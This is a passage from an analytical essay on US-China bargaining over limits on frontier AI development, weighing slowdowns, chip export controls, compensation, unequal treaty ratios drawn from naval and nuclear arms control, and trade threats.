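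Most of the essay was about American law. Amodei proposed risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and government power to control the pace of frontier development. On its own, Anthropic also delayed the main training run for its next model by six weeks, and it will experiment with waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones.

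These steps can be used to estimate how much of its lead over China, if any, the United States has given up so far. Lifland estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. A 14-day wait, if the company kept to it throughout the period of fastest progress, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, or roughly 6% of an eight-month lead. The national lead might shrink by less than that, since other American companies can carry on.

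Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is over how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and Lifland reads him as expecting a domestic slowdown to be nearly enough. The AI Futures Project thinks many years of slowdown are necessary. The American lead is much shorter than that, so China would have to slow down too.

Its plan therefore puts the steps in a different order. The United States would pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate a deal such as Plan A or the stricter draft by Scher and colleagues. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while their government tried to slow China down.

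An opening pause would be a believable signal because it would shrink the American lead. On Gan's path, a three-month pause would use up about two-fifths of that lead. Ma Jihua, the telecommunications analyst, predicted in September that no company would slow down, and said each wanted the others to slow while it kept going. A real pause would prove him wrong, which a delay worth two or three days does not. But it would not address the complaint about chips, and it would greatly strengthen the case of the American critics who feared a gift to China.

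### Whether both complaints can be right

Leavy says a slowdown would help China, and *Global Times* says it would hold China back. Both can be right if they are talking about different proposals. In the table, the American lead starts at eight months. A slowdown is assumed to last long enough to delay progress by six months, and tighter chip controls are assumed to add 12 months to the lead, raising it from eight months to 20, which is within the range McGuire expects. The six- and 12-month figures are only illustrations.

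| Proposal | American lead afterward |
|---|---|
| No change in policy | 8 months |
| Only the United States slows down | 2 months |
| Both countries slow down equally | 8 months |
| Tighter chip controls, no slowdown | 20 months |
| Tighter chip controls, and only the United States slows down | 14 months |
| Freeze in place | 8 months |
| Common ceiling that lasts until China reaches it | none |

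Leavy and Johnson are worried that the United States would slow down and get nothing in return, which would reduce its lead to two months. *Global Times* is worried about the chip controls. Amodei asked for both a slowdown and chip controls, and on these numbers China would end up further behind than it is now, even though American companies had slowed down. The Chinese critics therefore describe his proposal more accurately than the American critics do.

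But this depends on the controls working. If smuggling and rentals continued and the controls added only three months, the lead would fall to five months and the American critics would be right. A slowdown would reduce the lead immediately, while the controls might take years to have their full effect, and a future president could lift them.

In a treaty that bound both countries, the American complaint would apply to a common ceiling and the Chinese complaint to a freeze in place, though neither complaint is mainly about such a treaty. A negotiator who proposed a "limit on AI" without saying which kind could therefore expect to hear both complaints.

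Americans who think about the next two years see a ceiling as stopping the country from using its lead. Over ten years, the main question is whether Chinese factories learn to make good chips. Bessent said in November that China was probably "many years behind" in building a chip industry. If he believes that, he should expect the United States to keep most of its advantage in compute through a pause of a few years, and his government has less reason to fear a mutual limit than its rhetoric suggests.

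Commentators measure the AI lead differently. Leavy counts downloads of open-weight models, where China is ahead. *Global Times* cites the narrow gap in test scores. Bauschard lists a dozen ways to lead in AI, including cyber defense, robotics, energy and integrating AI into institutions, and notes that different countries could lead in different areas. A ceiling could easily end the United States' lead in models while leaving it ahead in compute, and each government could then honestly report a different result.

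If the two complaints are about the same treaty, period and measure, they contradict each other, because a lead cannot grow and shrink at the same time. Each government could still believe it was the loser, as in the earlier example where each expected to hold 60% of control after a race.

### When the source of an offer lowers its value

People tend to value a proposal less because an adversary made it, which psychologists call *reactive devaluation*. One of the two governments would probably have to propose a ceiling first, and the other could then see it as unequal even if its terms were fair.

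In the original experiment, in 1986, Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues stopped pedestrians and described a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. They kept the terms the same but varied who had supposedly proposed them. When people thought the plan came from President Reagan, 90% said it was even-handed or favored the United States. The share was 80% when they thought it came from a group of policy analysts and 44% when they thought it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

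Some of that drop may reflect good reasoning rather than prejudice, because a rival is more likely to propose a deal that helps the rival. Suppose someone hears the plan from neutral analysts and sees a 20% chance that it favors the Soviet Union. This person also thinks Gorbachev is five times as likely to propose a plan if it favors his country as he is if it doesn't. Learning that the plan is his changes the odds that it favors the Soviet Union from 1:4 to 5:4, which is a 56% chance. The chance that it is fair or better for the United States falls to 44%, the same as the share in the experiment. The example shows that a sensible person could react this strongly, but it doesn't show how the pedestrians were thinking, because a share of pedestrians is not one person's estimate.

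The effect should be weaker for governments than for pedestrians, because governments have experts who can study the terms for months, and they can ask for changes. The American and Soviet governments signed their treaty on intermediate-range missiles only a year after the experiment. But missiles are easy to count, and nobody can say with much confidence what an AI ceiling would do to the balance of power. When terms are harder to judge, a government will rely more on what it thinks of the country that proposed them.

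Leaders also have to consider their voters or their party. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader's letter in The Straits Times, cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more resistant to cooperating against a common threat. The writer, a freelance policy adviser, acknowledges that the study did not cover political leaders. Still, an American president who calls China a grave danger while asking the Senate to approve a treaty with it could expect similar resistance.

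Amodei's essay is a poor test of reactive devaluation because it openly asked for measures that would hurt China, which people could dislike without being biased. The reaction to the planned AI talks in July is a somewhat better example. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington had asked for talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They treated the offer itself as evidence of American weakness. But they also had some substantive reason to object, since the agenda was expected to include protecting American intellectual property.

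### What the governments may want in private

Both governments have reasons to exaggerate what they would lose under a ceiling. A country that claims a large loss can ask for more in return, and a leader who admits fearing AI gives the other side leverage. Public statements therefore probably make the bargain look more unequal than either government believes it is.

Actions are better evidence than statements, though they can be ambiguous. The United States tightened its chip rules in the same week as a friendly summit, which suggests that it values its lead in compute more than goodwill in Beijing. China's behavior is harder to interpret. It objects strongly to export controls, but Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip they can buy with a license, because China is trying to develop its own. He has an interest in saying so. If he is right, Beijing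 may care more about independence from American suppliers than about access to their second-best chips, and offering to sell it more of them would gain less cooperation than its objections suggest.

China has shown some signs of interest in limits. The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai described the long-term prospects for cooperation with the United States on AI as promising. But neither statement endorses a mutual ceiling. "Security risks" can mean anything from hacking to political dissent, and a university in China is not free to contradict its government on such a sensitive subject.

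Chinese AI companies would probably do well under a common ceiling and badly under a freeze in place. Like the scholars, they would be unwise to take a public position before their government does.

Opinion polls could help if they described one specific ceiling to people in both countries and, as Stillinger and Ross did, varied who had proposed it. General questions would not be enough, because someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still oppose a treaty with China, and someone who wants their country to win may support a limit that inspectors can enforce.

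The most direct test would be for the United States to privately offer China a mutual limit, with chip controls open to negotiation. If Beijing refused, it would be hard to argue that China objects only to the controls. If Washington would never make such an offer, the Chinese critics are at least right that it values the controls more than the limit.

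## Terms that could even out the costs

A ceiling that costs one country more than the other could still be acceptable to both if the agreement included something to make up the difference. Negotiators could offer money or access to AI models, change China's supply of chips, set a different limit for each country, or threaten whoever refuses to sign.

### Money and shared models

Compensation works only if the agreement creates a gain for the two countries to divide. In the worked example from "What it means for one country to lose more", the American share of control fell from 60% in a race to 45% under a ceiling. The table adds a payment from China to the United States that leaves both with the same gain, assuming a unit is worth the same to each.

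| Race compared with ceiling | US gain | Chinese gain | Chinese payment | Gain for each afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% risk against 10%, higher costs | 1.08 | 1.92 | 0.42 | 1.50 |
| 10% risk in both, higher costs | 0.06 | 1.14 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 10% risk in both, equal costs | −0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0 |

With a 10% risk and higher racing costs, the United States would have refused the original deal if it minded even slightly that China gained more. The payment closes that gap, so the United States no longer has a reason to refuse out of rivalry. If costs are also equal, the ceiling only moves control from one country to the other. Compensating the United States would use up everything China had gained, so neither country would have a reason to sign.

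China compensates the United States in this example because it gains more from the ceiling. A member of the AI Futures Project, replying to a critic of Plan A, wrote that the country falling behind will generally have more reason to want a deal than the leader. If so, China should be willing to make concessions. It could guarantee supplies of critical minerals, open its market to American AI services or accept stricter inspections.

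Under a freeze in place, China would give up its chance to catch up, and the United States might have to compensate it. Scher and Thiergart mention giving China the previous generation of American models. But with an American lead of only three to nine months, those models may be little better than what Chinese developers already have. The offer would be worth much more if the gap had grown to two years.

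*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that both governments back a single laboratory, which would be the best in the world. If they shared its models equally, neither could fall behind the other. The United States has better models and far more compute, so at the start it would contribute much more than China for an equal share. Each government would also have to trust the other not to run a better laboratory in secret.

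Payments could fail for more ordinary reasons. Congress would probably have to approve any money for China, and few members would want to defend that vote. The agreement might also end early. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* notes that Plan A itself gives about a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years. That is roughly 6% a year, so the payer would be wise to use installments. Access to models that run in the provider's data centers works well as an installment, because the provider can cut it off. A country can't take back a model's parameters once it has handed them over.

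### Chips as a bargaining term

The United States has already charged for access to its chips, but it took payment in cash. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume selling advanced chips to China if they gave the Treasury 15% of the revenue. Trump had first asked for 20% (Bauerle Danzman, *A Strategy of Extraction*, 2026). In December he allowed sales of more powerful chips for a 25% share (FDD, *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips*, 2025).

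AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* cites reports that Chinese companies ordered more than two million H200 chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, the Treasury's share would be $15 billion, or about 2% of what four American technology companies planned to spend in one year. Bessent later said that Chinese companies had ordered few, so the real sum may be far smaller. Even $15 billion could not make up for losing a lead in AI.

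China accepted no limits on AI in return for Washington's December decision to give it access to chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that Trump seemed to have received nothing from Beijing for the decision, and that he had won a trade truce six weeks earlier without offering any chips. Once Washington has conceded chips, it can't offer them again in exchange for a ceiling.

A larger chip supply for China would best suit a treaty that froze each country's AI capability at its current level. China would be stuck with weaker models but could run more copies of them, which would help its factories and offices. The United States would give up part of its lead in compute.

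Beijing might not value the offer highly, though. FDD reported that Chinese authorities would limit purchases of some approved chips and exclude them from subsidy programs. The Carnegie Endowment expected Beijing to make customers keep using Huawei's chips and buy foreign ones only to fill gaps. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) said China didn't even want the chips. Chipmaking machines would be worth more to China because they would reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers, but Washington would be even more reluctant to sell them. Fudan University quoted Secretary of State Marco Rubio calling it "dumb" to sell leading technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead.

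Renting chips to China would be safer for the United States than selling them. If Chinese companies rented from American cloud providers, as in one of Rhodium Group's scenarios, the providers could cut off access after a breakout. Friedman favors reversible concessions, including conditional relief from export controls. But China has spent years trying to escape this kind of dependence, so it would find renting less attractive than buying.

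AI Frontiers suggests using exports to hold the American compute advantage at a fixed, favorable level rather than maximizing it. Suppose the target is five to one and the United States has 9 units of compute. China could have 1.8 units, so if it already had 1, it could buy another 0.8. If the United States later had 18 units and China had 4 from its own factories, the ratio would be 4.5 to 1 even without exports. The method therefore fails if Chinese production grows fast enough, unless China also agrees to limit it.

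### Ratios in naval and nuclear treaties

A treaty could explicitly set unequal limits. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000.

Japanese naval planners had wanted 70% of the American total, not 60%. They believed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific would have to be about 50% stronger than the defenders. The American fleet would be 43% stronger than Japan's at a 70% ratio and 67% stronger at 60%.

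Japan accepted the lower figure partly because it could not afford a building race against a much larger economy. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases in the Philippines, Guam, Hong Kong and most of their other possessions in the western Pacific, which made it harder for them to fight near Japan.

The treaty probably left Japan stronger relative to the United States than a race would have, but many Japanese officers resented it because it publicly ranked their country below the two leading naval powers. In 1934 Japan asked for the same upper limit for all the major navies, much like a common ceiling. The United States and Britain refused, saying they had to defend more than one ocean. Japan then gave notice that it would leave, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936. The ratio was not the only cause, since Japan had by then seized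 Manchuria and left the League of Nations. Still, the limits on capital ships lasted more than 13 years, longer than the 11 years between the deal and the end of the pause in Plan A's scenario.

A compute ratio of 5:3 would let China grow from today's 1 unit to 5.4 if the United States stayed at 9. Beijing might still reject a treaty that gave it the smaller number, as Japanese officers did.

Americans also disliked getting the smaller number in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their long-range missile launchers for five years. The Americans could have 1,710 and the Soviets 2,358, or 38% more. President Nixon's administration considered this fair because the United States had more than twice as many strategic warheads and about three times as many long-range bombers, and the agreement limited neither.

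Senator Henry Jackson considered the 1972 SALT I agreement unfair. At his urging, Congress asked the president to make sure that no future treaty gave the United States lower limits than the Soviet Union. In 1974 the two governments agreed to limit each side to a total of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, and they kept equal totals in the SALT II treaty of 1979. The Senate never approved that treaty, in part because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

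Chinese officials may draw a less encouraging lesson from this history. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a columnist recalls mentioning American-Soviet nuclear coordination to a counterpart in Beijing, who replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

In both cases, politicians cared a lot about the number written in the treaty, even when other advantages made up for an unequal one. AI negotiators could therefore set an equal limit and leave the inequality out of the text. A common ceiling on capability that did not mention the total number of chips would give China equal status and show the Senate equal numbers, while leaving the United States with about nine times as much compute as China.

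#### Why AI is harder to count

A naval ratio worked because governments could agree on how to measure a battleship's tonnage. AI has no equivalent measure, and a model as uneven as Kimi K3 cannot meaningfully be called three-fifths as capable as its rivals. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Leicht says the industry has yet to agree on whether "paced" development refers to what models can do, how companies allocate compute, or how they divide resources between current and new models.

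Chips are much easier to count. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarize Plan A, estimate that about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centers that governments could declare. The monitoring hardware would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data center. A fixed ratio of chips is therefore feasible, but it would not keep capability at the same ratio.

A country allowed fewer chips could obey the ratio exactly and still match the other's capability, because software improves while the hardware stays the same. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a lead of less than six months in methods would be enough to make up for having only three-fifths as many chips.

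Limits on nuclear missiles had a milder version of this problem. After 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union stayed within their launcher limits but added thousands of warheads by putting several on a single missile. However, they had to flight-test those missiles, and each side could watch the other's tests. A better way to train AI may exist only in a company's private code, so a chip ratio would also need limits on research.

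### Goldstein and Salib's trade threat

In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (March 2025), Goldstein and Salib called international collaboration the rational American response to Chinese progress. In October 2026, soon after Amodei's first essay on pacing, they argued that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They added that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal.

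Their premise rules out an indefinite freeze in place but not a common ceiling. The threat is meant for a situation in which China would rather race than accept even an equal deal, perhaps because it expects to win or thinks the danger is small.

Gan's formula can illustrate when such a threat might work. Suppose each government expects 60% of control in a race and 50% under a ceiling, and development costs the same either way. Both expect a 10% risk of catastrophe under the ceiling, but the United States puts the risk in a race at 40% and China puts it at 10%. By their own estimates, the United States gains 0.66 from the ceiling and China loses 0.36.

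Washington could pay China any amount between those two figures, and both countries would expect to benefit. It could instead threaten to cut off trade. If Beijing thought there was a 50% chance that Washington would follow through, the cutoff would have to cost China at least 0.72 to change its decision.

A successful threat costs Washington less than a payment because Washington never has to carry out the threat. But if Chinese retaliation would also cost the United States 0.72, a cutoff would cost more than the deal was worth, and Beijing could assume that Washington was bluffing. If retaliation would cost only 0.3, carrying out the threat would make sense if it had at least a 45% chance of getting China to agree.

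#### China's ability to retaliate

Recent history suggests that retaliation would be expensive. China restricted exports of rare-earth magnets in 2025, which disrupted car production from April to June. RANE (2025) reports that by mid-July the White House had rolled back several restrictions, including one on software for designing advanced chips. TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025) reports that in October Washington suspended a rule extending its export controls to the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, and Beijing suspended new limits on rare earths.

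The truce then restrained Washington in other disputes. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) found that the administration refrained from new export controls or sanctions in response to Chinese cyberespionage because it feared upsetting the truce. Washington has since become bolder, tightening its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen summit, which still went ahead. Even so, Rhodium Group expects concern about retaliation to keep the United States from committing fully to tighter controls.

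China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay, applies a theory by the political scientist William Norris that helps explain this record. Economic pressure works under three conditions:

- The country applying it needs the trade less than its target does.
- The target cannot easily buy the same goods elsewhere.
- The demand is small enough for the target to accept.

The essay concludes that American pressure on China over the past decade met none of them. China controls about 70% of the world's rare-earth supply, and several American chipmakers earned more in China than at home. When tariffs made Chinese goods more expensive, companies bought from countries such as Vietnam and Mexico instead. Washington was in effect asking China to accept lasting dependence, which Beijing considered intolerable.

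Trade throttling does better on the last condition. China would concede less by joining a mutual ceiling than by accepting permanent inferiority, so Goldstein and Salib's threat has a better chance of working than the pressure McGuire recommends, which is meant to widen the American lead. Threatening to withhold advanced chips would also meet the second condition, since China has no good substitute. But Washington has already restricted most of that supply, so it would have to threaten trade in ordinary goods, where China has more alternatives and American businesses have more to lose.

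McFaul (2026) warns in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* that a sharp break with the Chinese economy would cost the United States more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade. That is an average of about $100 billion a year, or roughly 0.3% of American output, although it may not include the damage from missing minerals and parts. A government that saw a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race would consider that loss well worth accepting, but an administration that backed down over magnets would have trouble convincing Beijing that it thought the risk was so high.

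Repeated threats could also make China less vulnerable to them. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that tighter export controls strengthen China's drive to acquire AI capability, because they deepen the dependence that motivates it. The United States could likewise become less vulnerable by developing other sources of rare earths. Nobody knows which country would be in the stronger position in five years.

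#### Trade penalties after signing

Trade threats may be more useful for enforcing an agreement than for obtaining one. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) suggests agreeing in advance on warning signs that would require developers to slow down, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research. The two countries would not need to trust each other if cheating were easy enough to detect and the penalties severe enough to deter it.

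A trade penalty would add to that loss. In Gan's main example, deterring a breakout would take about a fifth less monitoring if a trade cutoff took another 0.5 from a country caught cheating. China's control of minerals weakens an American threat before the two countries sign, but afterward it would give Beijing a way to punish American cheating, so each country would have something to lose by breaking the agreement.

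### When one term undoes another

If the United States offered more chips to make a freeze in place acceptable to China, the extra chips would shorten China's catch-up time, leaving the United States less time to respond to a breakout. The table extends Gan's model to a China that is six months behind. It leaves out knowledge spillover, which would shorten all the times.

| American chips to Chinese chips | Chinese catch-up time at the start | How long the freeze holds |
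|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 10.9 months | about 10 months |
| 5 to 1 | 8.7 months | about 5 months |
| 3 to 1 | 7.1 months | less than a month |
| 5 to 3 | 5.6 months | cannot start |

The durations depend on Gan's illustrative payoffs and monitoring costs, but more Chinese chips would shorten them under other plausible values too. More intrusive monitoring would help, but China would then be giving up some of its security in exchange for chips.

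Threats also make chip offers less valuable to Beijing. If Washington has just threatened to cut off trade, Beijing has good reason to expect that Washington will use any new supply of chips as leverage.

A common ceiling would respect China's status and require less compensation for China, but the United States would give up its lead in models. Friedman sees this conflict as central to Plan A. Access to American algorithms and time to catch up would attract Beijing, but these are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. A deal that kept a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like "technologically enforced containment."

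The most promising compromise may be to let China catch up in models while the United States keeps its lead in chips. But once the models were equal, China would be more exposed if either side broke the ceiling, because it has fewer chips. Beijing would therefore want more chips or a limit on American ones, and either would shrink the lead that made the ceiling tolerable to Washington.
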